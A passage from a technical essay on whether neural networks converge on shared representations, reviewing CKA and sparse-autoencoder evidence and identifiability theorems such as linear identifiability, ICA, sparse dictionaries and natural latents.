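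By CKA, the three decoder-only models resembled one another more than any of them resembled FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, they scored between 0.16 and 0.42 with one another, but at most 0.11 with FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, by this measure, architectural family predicts similarity better than a model's developer or data source does. Shared-neighbour scores didn't clearly separate the groups, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 among the decoder-only models and from 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5.

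The result therefore depends on CKA, which behaved strangely in the same study. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the only pair for which he could run the full comparison, he also measured the similarity of untrained copies:

| Middle layers | Shared neighbours | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained copies** | 0.05–0.06 | 0.95 | 0.81–0.82 |
| **Trained models** | 0.18–0.30 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.013–0.015 |

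Training greatly lowered the CKA similarity between the two models. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few neurons with very large activity, which dominate the measure in trained models. If he is right, the low scores for FLAN-T5 may reflect those neurons more than how the models represent meaning.

Some independent evidence supports an effect of architecture. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate one model's activity into another's, then checked whether the translated activity for a question was closest, out of 20 candidates, to the target model's own activity for that question. This worked 45% to 50% of the time between decoder-only models, but only 5% of the time, the chance rate, from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. However, FLAN-T5 was the only model of its family in the study and also had a different training objective, so either its architecture or its objective could be responsible.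 Comparing developers is also a weak test of the effect of data, because all four companies may have used much the same web text.

Untrained networks are useful controls because they can't have learned anything about the world, so any similarity between them must come from their design and their inputs. That similarity can be high. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). We can't subtract the untrained score from the trained one, because training changes both networks and may replace the similarity they began with. But if a measure gives untrained networks a high score, a high score for trained networks is not by itself evidence that they have learned the same things.

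Other comparisons suggest that networks can agree even when their designs differ. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites evidence that two image networks with different structures, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, learn similar final representations. However, they still share a convolutional design, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The paper also cites a study of variational autoencoders, which compress their input into a short code and then reconstruct it. Encoders with different settings and objectives learned similar representations in every layer except the ones that compute the mean and variance. Those layers define the code, so the networks differed in the part that matters most for identifying their features.

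### Linear structure in the data

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trace convergence to the relationship between objects and their attributes. They propose that a network's activity for an object X is

activity = A × (Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of ones and zeros marking the few attributes X has. M gives the weight this network puts on each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A holds the network's direction for each attribute. A, M and the noise differ from network to network, but Z depends only on the object.

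If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity between two objects depends mostly on the attributes they share. Say a harbour has water, boats, sky and buildings, a lake has water, boats, sky and trees, and a street has sky, buildings, cars and people. A network that weights all attributes equally gives harbour and lake a similarity of 3/4 = 0.75, and harbour and street 2/4 = 0.5. Suppose another network puts 70% of the squared weight on water when it is present, and otherwise weights attributes equally. It gives harbour and lake a similarity of 0.9, and harbour and street about 0.32. The lake is the harbour's nearest neighbour in both networks, though the distances differ. This would explain why Gröger and colleagues found that networks agree more on neighbours than on distances.

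Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea on 24 models of text, images or both. They trained an SAE on each model separately, and the SAE entries usually had more neighbours in common across models than the raw activity did, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's average activity also made the models agree more. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than rare ones. The shortfall for rare words was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, just as sampling error is proportional to 1/√n for a sample of size n. The effect persisted when they used only single-token words or only words of one part of speech.

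These results suggest that much of the agreement comes from structure in the data, but they don't show that the world itself has this structure. People took the pictures and wrote the captions, so the common attributes may be the ones people notice and mention. The frequency effect fits the shared-design hypothesis equally well. With more examples, each model's estimate of a word gets closer to its target, but if the models learn from the same web pages, that target may just be how people use the word on the web.

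Bangachev and colleagues also used a regression to see which properties of two models predict their agreement. Pairs agreed more when both models had been trained on a lot of data and when both were recent. They suggest that recent models are closer to the ground truth, but recent models may also share more of their data and training methods.

### The easiest features

Networks might agree only on the features that are easiest to learn. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features. The easy feature could be computed with a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one depended on them in a highly nonlinear way. The network got both right on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in activity and the hard feature for about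 5%.

This imbalance can make very different networks look alike. Suppose two networks have the same easy feature, with a variance of 10, but their hard features are unrelated and have a variance of 1. If each feature has one direction and nothing else is going on, then

CKA = (10 × 10) / (10² + 1²) = 100 / 101 ≈ 0.99

Two networks with the same hard feature and unrelated easy ones would score only 1/101, about 0.01. Lampinen and colleagues describe a similar distortion in experiments that used representational similarity analysis. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks that all learned the same hard features looked less like one another than like networks that had learned only easy ones.

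Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. When researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another part is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to detect whether exactly one of two conditions holds, a network can draw its internal boundaries in different places, and the resulting patterns of activity can't always be turned into one another. Networks that compute the same hard feature in different ways will therefore look different even though they agree about it, while easy features make networks look more alike than they are.

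Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, as well as some biases toward features that are common in the data. If large models have the same biases, CKA mostly compares their easiest and most common features. Agreement on those features may still reflect something real, but it is a poor guide to the other features, which may matter just as much to what the networks do. If "easy" means easy for networks of this kind, agreement on easy features may reflect how these networks learn, as the shared-design hypothesis would predict.

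Lampinen and colleagues also worry about using the agreement between two individuals as a ceiling for a model's score. Features that both individuals compute, but in incompatible ways, lower that ceiling, so a model could reach it without having those features. The ceiling from two SAE runs in the previous section may have the same weakness.

### When the tool supplies the features

SAEs give a list of features instead of a single score, but researchers still have to check what an SAE finds in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Their main measure was automatic interpretability. A language model reads passages in which an SAE entry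 is active and writes an explanation of the entry. It then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the entry.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The only version that scored near chance was a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in smaller models.

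Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation that also bears on agreement between networks. Suppose the input is already a sum of a few features from a long list, x = Dz, where z holds their strengths and D their directions. A random layer multiplies x by random weights W, giving (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same z. Another network with different random weights W′ would give (W′D)z, with the same strengths. SAEs trained on the two networks might then find matching entries although neither network has learned anything. In trained networks too, some matching entries might come from the text itself.

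Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity is spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the entries become more abstract. In random models, entries tended to respond to one or a few particular words in every layer. The two kinds of entry therefore differ in a way the interpretability score doesn't capture, and Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. They also discuss earlier studies with the opposite result. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be unusual, because many of its meaningful concepts are also rare.

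Recurrence may be a better test than interpretability. In the studies from the previous section, fewer entries matched between models when one of them was untrained, and SAE entries on an untrained GPT-2 were much less stable from run to run. So matching entries probably reflect training to some extent, though the networks may still have learned the structure of their shared data rather than that of the world.

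Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the test by using trained networks and making part of the SAE random. In one version, the SAE's directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points (a cosine of at least 0.8). In others, they fixed the directions or the weights that decide when an entry is active. Averaged over these experiments, the partly random SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

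| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Trained entries may still be better in ways that these tests don't detect. But if entries close to random directions do almost as well, good test results give little reason to think that an SAE has found the network's own features. This may also help explain why SAEs with different starting weights learn different entries.

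Synthetic data allows a stricter check, because researchers know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of entries and the right level of sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and three other types recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

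This means the tool itself can produce agreement. SAEs trained on two networks could both find the features that are common in the data and miss the rare ones, so they would agree even if the networks handled the rare features quite differently.

### Comparisons independent enough to count

A convincing comparison would involve two systems with different data, architectures and objectives. We would measure their similarity against that of untrained copies, using a tool that can recover known features. Brains seem promising because AI researchers did not design them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Most gave a person and a model the same material, then used a linear map to predict the person's brain activity from the model's activity. Several found that larger models gave better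 predictions, and López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis.

Lin and colleagues ran the control that matters most here, comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. With that control, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Brains are also less independent of language models than they seem, because those models learn from text that people wrote. If a model resembles a reader's brain, the cause may be the world that both represent or the human thinking that the text records.

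Truly independent comparisons are even rarer among the models that matter most in practice. Huh and colleagues observe that AI systems are becoming more alike in architecture and capabilities, and the web data they train on also overlaps. The controlled studies all have limits. Li, Vu and colleagues varied data and tasks but used the same architecture within each pair. Cárdenas Piepereit varied the architecture, but the training objective changed with it. Bangachev and colleagues compared many kinds of model, but all were already trained and none had more than 4 billion parameters.

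The best available comparison between artificial systems may be between models trained only on images and models trained only on text. Their training data differ far more than those of two language models, although people produced both the photographs and the text, and many models of both kinds are transformers. But Koepke and colleagues found that such models agreed mainly on broad categories.

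## What the uniqueness theorems guarantee

No experiment has yet compared two systems that share nothing except the world they represent. A proof that any system meeting certain conditions must end up with the same representation could make up for this. We could then explain agreement between networks without appealing to shared data or design. Statisticians call a representation identifiable when the data and certain assumptions determine it uniquely, up to a specified transformation. Several identifiability theorems apply to neural networks. For each one, we need to know which transformation it leaves undetermined and whether real networks meet its conditions.

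### Co-occurrence statistics and the kernel

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world, which is a sequence of separate events. Each way of observing it, such as photographs or captions, is deterministic and bijective, so the same event always gives the same photograph and different events give different ones. A learner receives pairs of observations. Positive pairs come from nearby moments, and negative pairs combine two observations drawn at random. The learner gives each observation a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors to classify the pair as positive or negative. This is contrastive learning, a common way of training image models without labels.

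We can work out what a perfect learner would do. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, let P(a) and P(b) be how often each occurs overall, and let r be the number of positive pairs per negative pair in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair (a, b) is positive are r × P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)). Under the usual training loss, the best score for a pair is the logarithm of these odds, so

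f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log r

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance and negative if less often. The second term is a constant. Because observation is bijective, the captions of two events occur together exactly as often as their photographs do. A learner trained on captions and one trained on photographs therefore get the same PMI for every pair, and so the same kernel up to a constant.

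For example, suppose a camera takes a picture every minute, and each shows either a cat or a car, equally often. Successive pictures show the same thing 80% of the time, so P(cat, cat) = P(car, car) = 0.4 and P(cat, car) = P(car, cat) = 0.1. With r = 2.5, the inner product of the cat vector with itself is log(2.5 × 0.4/0.25) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Its inner product with the car vector is log(2.5 × 0.1/0.25) = log 1 = 0, so the two vectors are perpendicular.

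If the camera moves to a street where successive pictures match only 60% of the time, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.2, the inner products become log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the angle between the vectors shrinks from 90 to 51 degrees. Cats and cars are the same as before, but they now appear close together more often. The learner recovers a co-occurrence statistic of its data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the shared kernel represents certain pairwise statistics of events, and they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning.

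The theorem fixes only the kernel, so it allows any rotation of the vectors. Even the angle between cat and car depends on the training ratio r as well as on the world. On the first camera's pictures, r = 5 would give inner products of log 8 and log 2, and an angle of about 71 degrees. With r = 1, no vectors fit exactly, since the squared length of cat + car would have to be negative. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists for some constant if the world is smooth enough, and they expect that this condition can be relaxed.

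Real data most plainly violate the assumption of bijective observation. Huh and colleagues say that no description conveys the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when observations lose information, two representations will align only up to a cap set by the information that the two kinds of input share. This fits the finding that vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories, but it is not a theorem. Most language models also learn by predicting the next word, not by telling positive pairs from negative ones.

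Huh and colleagues also checked the idea on colours. They computed the PMI between the colours of nearby pixels in a set of small photographs, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that frequent neighbours lay close together. The arrangement roughly matched one derived from language models' representations of 20 colour words, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. Co-occurrence in pictures and in text can therefore lead to similar structure for at least one simple property. But the researchers had to rotate and rescale the arrangements before comparing them, so the match is not evidence about which axes are the features.

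### Equal predictions and the final layer

Language models and most classifiers end in the same way. The last layer before the output turns the input x into a list of M numbers, f(x). Each possible output y, such as a word or a category, has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The model then gives y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form give the same probabilities for every input and output, then f′(x) = A f(x) for a single invertible matrix A, provided that the outputs are diverse enough.

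The proof is short. Take two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum in the denominator cancels. Taking the logarithm gives

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂))

Since the two models assign equal probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Each pair of outputs therefore gives one linear equation that connects f′(x) to f(x). The diversity condition guarantees M pairs whose difference vectors g(y₁) − g(y₂) are linearly independent in both models. These pairs give M independent equations for the M unknown components of f′(x), so we can solve for it. The solution is A f(x), where A is the same for every input because the difference vectors don't depend on x.

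Two models can give identical answers even if one has neurons that stand for cat and car and the other has neurons that stand for their sum and difference. This is the change of axes that Elhage and colleagues described. Roeder and colleagues add that the last layers of two such models can differ only by a change of axes.

The diversity condition needs at least M + 1 possible outputs, where M is the number of neurons in the last layer. If a model with two neurons in that layer had only two possible outputs, "cat" and "not cat", they would give one equation for two unknowns, leaving part of its activity undetermined. A classifier with 10 categories and 512 neurons in its last layer fails for the same reason. Language models usually have enough outputs. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible output tokens and a far narrower last layer.

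The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where much of the work on features takes place. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. The theorem also requires two models to give exactly equal probabilities, which no two separately trained models do.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

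Roeder and colleagues found in experiments that models came closer to agreeing up to a linear map as they grew and trained on more data. But Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly equal representations when closeness of predictions is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the usual measure of how close two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical.

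Their construction starts with a model in which all the output vectors g(y) have the same length ρ, and each input lies closest in direction to the vector of its correct answer. A second model has the same output vectors with the labels swapped, and its inputs are moved to match. With the right swap, no linear map turns one arrangement of inputs into the other. Increasing ρ makes both models more certain of the same answers, so the KL divergence between them shrinks toward zero while the inputs stay where they were. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 if the representations matched up to an invertible linear map, never rose above 0.001.

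An example with three outputs shows how this can happen. Two models look at a photograph of a cat, and both are almost sure that it is a cat. The first gives "dog" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "car" 1 in 100 million, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0001 × log(10,000) ≈ 0.0009. But the representation depends on the logarithm of the ratio between "dog" and "car", which is about +9.2 in the first model and −9.2 in the second, so the first places the photograph towards dogs and the second towards cars. This difference hardly affects the training loss, and Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss while their representations are far from linearly related.

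They looked for the same effect in image classifiers with ten categories and a last layer of two neurons. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships after one training run, and between automobiles and horses after another. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker support for the theorem than it looks, because the classifiers' predictions weren't close (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1) and a two-neuron layer leaves very little room to arrange ten categories.

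A stricter distance does give a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues measure how much the models' log-probabilities vary relative to each other across inputs and outputs. Using log-probabilities rather than probabilities makes unlikely outputs count too. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, ignoring linear maps, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of neurons in the layer and 1 is the greatest possible dissimilarity. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for a layer of two neurons but about 0.00065 for a layer of 768. The classifiers in Nielsen and colleagues' own experiments were too far apart for it to apply. On a simple artificial task, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations, so something other than the training loss may be pushing large networks toward agreement.

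### Independent factors

The results so far determine a representation up to a rotation at best, and usually only up to an invertible linear map. Narrowing it further requires an assumption about the true factors behind the data.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are statistically independent, so knowing one does not help predict the others. Suppose half of all photographs contain a cat, half contain a car, and the two are independent. "Cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are not independent, because if the sum is 2, the difference must be 0, but if the sum is 1, the difference is 1 or −1. Independence therefore identifies cat and car as the factors, which neither the kernel nor equal predictions could do.

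This works in general when the network's activity is an invertible linear mixture of the factors and at most one factor has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The proof uses the fact that if two linear mixtures of independent factors are independent of each other, any factor that appears in both must be Gaussian (the Darmois–Skitovich theorem). With at most one Gaussian factor, the only independent components are therefore the factors themselves, up to order and scale. Gaussian factors are the exception because two of them with equal variance form a round cloud of points, whose coordinates stay independent however we rotate it.

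Because of the same exception, independence does not identify the factors when the mixing can be nonlinear, as it is between objects and pixels. Stretching any two independent continuous factors separately can make each one Gaussian with variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees then gives new factors that are also independent. Every step is reversible, so some nonlinear mixing function would produce exactly the same data from the new factors. Nonlinear ICA therefore needs more information, often an observed variable, such as time or a category, that changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways. Roeder and colleagues point out that this requirement resembles their diversity condition.

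*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues that reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one. Under the theorem, if data come from a particular kind of process and a classifier reaches the lowest possible loss on them, the classifier's representation is a linear function of the true factors. Klindt and colleagues take this as a reason to hope that networks recover the variables that produced the data. But they admit that the theorem assumes as many neurons as factors, which superposition contradicts. The theorem also treats the factors as coordinates of points on a sphere, and such coordinates can't be independent because their squares always add up to the same number.

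Real factors are often correlated, as boats are with water. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods relying on independence become unreliable when factors are correlated.

### Sparse factors

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that few factors are active at once, rather than that the factors are independent, and this allows for more factors than neurons. Suppose a layer with M neurons encodes N features, at most K of which are active for any input, and that its activity is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

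Suppose first that we know the directions. If two lists of strengths give the same activity, subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. If every set of 2K directions is linearly independent, the differences must all be zero, so the two lists are the same. A layer with M neurons has room for at most M independent directions, so this condition requires K to be at most M/2. In the pentagon network, with five features in two neurons, the condition holds if only one feature is active at a time and fails if two can be, which is why its activity was ambiguous.

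Usually we don't know the directions, but we can recover them from the data. Suppose K = 2. The activity for pictures that contain only cat and sky, at various strengths, fills a plane through the origin, and the activity for pictures of cats and trees fills another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the cat direction. A rival dictionary of the same size also has only finitely many pairs of directions, and so finitely many planes. With enough pictures of each combination, one of its planes must contain so many points from the cat-and-sky plane that the two planes coincide. The rival dictionary therefore has the same planes, which meet in the same lines, so its directions must be the same apart from their order and scale. Klindt and colleagues credit the full result to Hillar and Sommer (2015).

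This is the strongest guarantee so far, because it yields a list of directions and not just a space. But the dictionary is unique only among those with the N and K that we assumed. For example, our two-neuron layer receives photographs of a cat, a car or both. If we assume two features that can be active together, the photographs fill the whole two-dimensional space, and any pair of directions would fit. If we assume three features, one active at a time, the theorem applies, and the unique answer is "cat", "car" and "cat and car together", although most people would call the third a mixture of the first two. Each choice of N and K could have its own unique dictionary, so this kind of uniqueness doesn't solve the problem that dictionaries have no natural size.

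Klindt and colleagues also give a rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If a layer has M neurons and represents N features, with K active at once, recovery works with high probability when M is larger than some constant times K log(N/K). For 100,000 features with 50 active, K log(N/K) is about 380, so a layer with 768 neurons could be large enough if the constant is small. With 200 active, it is about 1,240, which is more than the layer's 768 neurons. Nobody knows N or K for a real language model.

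Even when the conditions hold, an SAE may miss the unique answer. Finding the sparsest description is computationally hard, and an SAE's encoder only approximates it with a single linear step followed by a simple nonlinear one. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that such an encoder is too simple for the best possible recovery, and suggest that this may explain why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree. This explanation should be taken seriously, since it would make the disagreement a fault of the tool. But SAEs would also disagree if the network's activity didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

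Some evidence supports the assumption that activity is a sum. Klindt and colleagues gave a vision model pictures of a dog, a cat, and the two together, and the first two representations added up approximately to the third. They say ten further examples support this, and that raw pixels don't add up in the same way. However, a pure sum can't encode which properties go together. "A blue triangle and a red square" and "a red triangle and a blue square" contain the same four parts, so a network that only added up their directions would represent them identically. Some properties, such as the orientation of an object, run in a circle rather than along a line. A network that handles such cases must do something the theorem doesn't describe.

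Since nobody knows the true factors of real data, Klindt and colleagues propose testing how easily people can interpret the features instead, assuming that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. This test would favour cat and car over their sum and difference. But a privileged decomposition can't rest on human judgement. They also note that these judgements depend on context. In a list containing apple, orange and android, the odd one out is android if we think of fruit, and orange if we think of operating systems.

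### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take a different approach, with no neurons or vectors in it. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations by a latent variable, something that the agent doesn't observe directly, written Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. The theorem has two background conditions:

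- Agreement: both models give the same joint probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know that agent's latent variable, which therefore accounts for everything the two observations have in common.

Given these, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

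To see why redundancy is enough, suppose we can compute Alice's variable from X₁ by one rule and from X₂ by another. The two results always match, including under Bob's model, which gives the observations the same probabilities. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so the two results are also independent given it. Independent quantities that always match can't vary, so Alice's variable has a single value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

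Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because mediation holds trivially once X₁ is known. Alice's variable can then be a function of his only if X₁ determines it. He could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too.

For example, someone takes two photographs at the same place, which is either a harbour or a street. Each photograph clearly shows which it is, and a separate coin toss for each decides whether it includes a passer-by. The photographs are independent given the place, and either one is enough to identify the place, so "harbour or street" is a natural latent. Bob might use a more detailed variable, such as the place together with whether the first photograph has a passer-by, but that variable still determines the place.

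Here is a case that fails. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice, and the two tosses are X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable is which coin was drawn. It satisfies mediation, because the tosses are independent once we know the coin. But a single toss does not determine which coin it was. If Bob uses the first toss as his variable and it lands heads, there is still a 10% chance that the coin is the one that favors tails. Both agents predict the tosses well, but Alice's variable is not a function of Bob's.

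With 100 tosses in each observation instead of one, either batch would nearly determine which coin it was, and the coin would be an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the guarantee weakens gradually in such cases. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits of information and redundancy by ε₂, Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. They calculate this bound for a coin whose bias could be anything, tossed in two batches of 1,000. One batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other has mostly heads or mostly tails, so any variable that explains the tosses, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

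Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that can be determined perfectly from either of them, and are otherwise independent. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example, since it can be estimated from any moderately large portion of the gas, and two distant portions are otherwise nearly independent. When a natural latent exists, any other natural latent for the same observations carries the same information. This is why the theorem matters to people who hold the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that most minds in one environment will settle on the same concepts.

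But the theorem fixes a variable only up to a relabelling of its values, and it doesn't split the variable into parts. Suppose each photograph also shows whether it is day or night. The natural latent is now the combination of place and time, which has four values. We can identify each value by asking whether the picture shows a harbour or a street, and whether it is day or night. We could also keep the second question and replace the first with whether the picture shows either a harbour by day or a street by night. This pair also identifies all four values, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either pair.

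The result also depends on which observations we consider and how we divide them in two. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the division. For networks, the theorem would show that one network's activity contains the information in the other's variable, but not that any particular direction or tool would reveal it. Networks would also have to meet the theorem's background conditions, but their predictions are never exactly equal, and the error bounds cover only failures of mediation and redundancy. We also don't know whether a network's activity accounts for everything that two parts of its input have in common. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited room for information will tend to use natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that account for what the two parts have in common, but they offer this as an intuition, not a result.

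### The smallest model that makes the same predictions

The idea that the smallest adequate description might be unique also appears in work on world models that unfold over time. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies transducers, systems with hidden states that take in an action, give an output and move to a new state. One example alternates between outputting 0 and 1, starting with 0, for as long as it receives the action "continue". Two hidden states are enough for this. A four-state version behaves identically, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state version.

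Merging can give different results, because some patterns of behaviour have several smallest transducers that can't be turned into one another. Cifuentes proves that this remains true even when a margin of error is allowed. Either of two restrictions restores uniqueness. In a predictive transducer, the hidden state holds no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs provide. The smallest such transducer has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same predictions, so it is unique up to the names of its states. In a linear transducer, the state is a vector that changes by a linear map at each step, and the smallest one is unique up to an invertible linear map.

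In both restricted cases, Cifuentes proves that uniqueness survives small differences in behaviour, under some further conditions. If two linear transducers behave almost identically, their smallest versions both map approximately onto the same transducer, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. This looks more encouraging than the result about KL divergence, but it applies to smallest models, and a trained network need not be small. It also assumes that networks contain such transducers. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly support this assumption for the predictive kind, and knows of none for the linear kind.

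A unique list of states doesn't determine a unique list of features, either. If the smallest model of our photographs has four states, for cat, car, both and neither, several pairs of yes-or-no questions would tell them apart. This is the same difficulty we had with place and time.

### What remains free

| Theorem | Main assumptions | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive kernels (Huh and colleagues) | Bijective observation; contrastive training that reaches the optimum | Any rotation, and a constant added to the kernel |
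| Linear identifiability (Roeder and colleagues) | Exactly equal predictions; more varied outputs than neurons | Any invertible linear map of the last layer; everything about earlier layers |
| Closeness in log-probabilities (Nielsen and colleagues) | A very small distance, counted over nearly all outputs | An invertible linear map, plus a bounded error |
| Linear ICA | Independent factors, at most one Gaussian; as many neurons as factors | Order and scale |
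| Sparse dictionaries (as told by Klindt and colleagues) | Activity is a sum of few features; known N and K; enough examples of each combination | Order and scale, for that choice of N and K |
| Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell) | Equal predictions; mediation; redundancy; an agreed division of the observations | Names of the values, and how the variable splits into parts |
| Smallest predictive model (Cifuentes) | The network contains a predictive transducer, reduced to its smallest form | Names of the states, and how they split into features |

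The theorems with the most realistic assumptions allow a whole family of decompositions. Those that single out one list of directions assume that the activity was built from such a list. This isn't circular, because the assumption could be false and the conclusion doesn't follow trivially from it. But using these theorems to support uniqueness, the third premise of the argument from agreement, requires first showing that the assumption holds for the networks in question.

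To establish a single privileged decomposition, a theorem would have to determine the parts up to order and scale, in the layers where researchers look for features. It would also have to hold for networks that are only roughly alike, with the kinds of differences that remain after ordinary training. Most importantly, we would need to be able to check its assumptions on a network without already knowing the features, and those assumptions would have to determine the number of features rather than leave it to the analyst. Sparse dictionary learning comes closest to meeting these requirements, but it gives no reason, based on the network itself, to treat "cat" and "car" as two parts without adding "cat and car together" as a third. Nothing in the activity of a single layer seems able to provide such a reason.

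## Testing whether networks that share features compute alike

The activity of one layer may not settle whether "cat and car together" is a single feature, but the way later layers use that activity might. To find out, researchers have to compare what networks compute, which they can't infer from shared representations alone. Suppose two networks both have a cat direction and a car direction, and both must say whether a picture shows exactly one of the two. The first might check that at least one is present and that they are not both present. The second might look for a cat without a car, then for a car without a cat, and answer yes if it finds either. The networks always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Braun, Grant and Saxe proved in 2025, for simplified networks with no nonlinear steps, that similar behaviour and similar representations can each occur without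 the other.

The best cases for studying this are very small networks that do arithmetic, because researchers can inspect every weight and test every input.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The networks usually learned to represent each number as a point on a circle, or on several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues argued that the networks used this shared representation in two different ways.

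The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1. Since a network works with coordinates instead of angles, it needs identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

These require the network to multiply one input by the other. A transformer can do this with attention, which determines how much each position in the input draws on the others.

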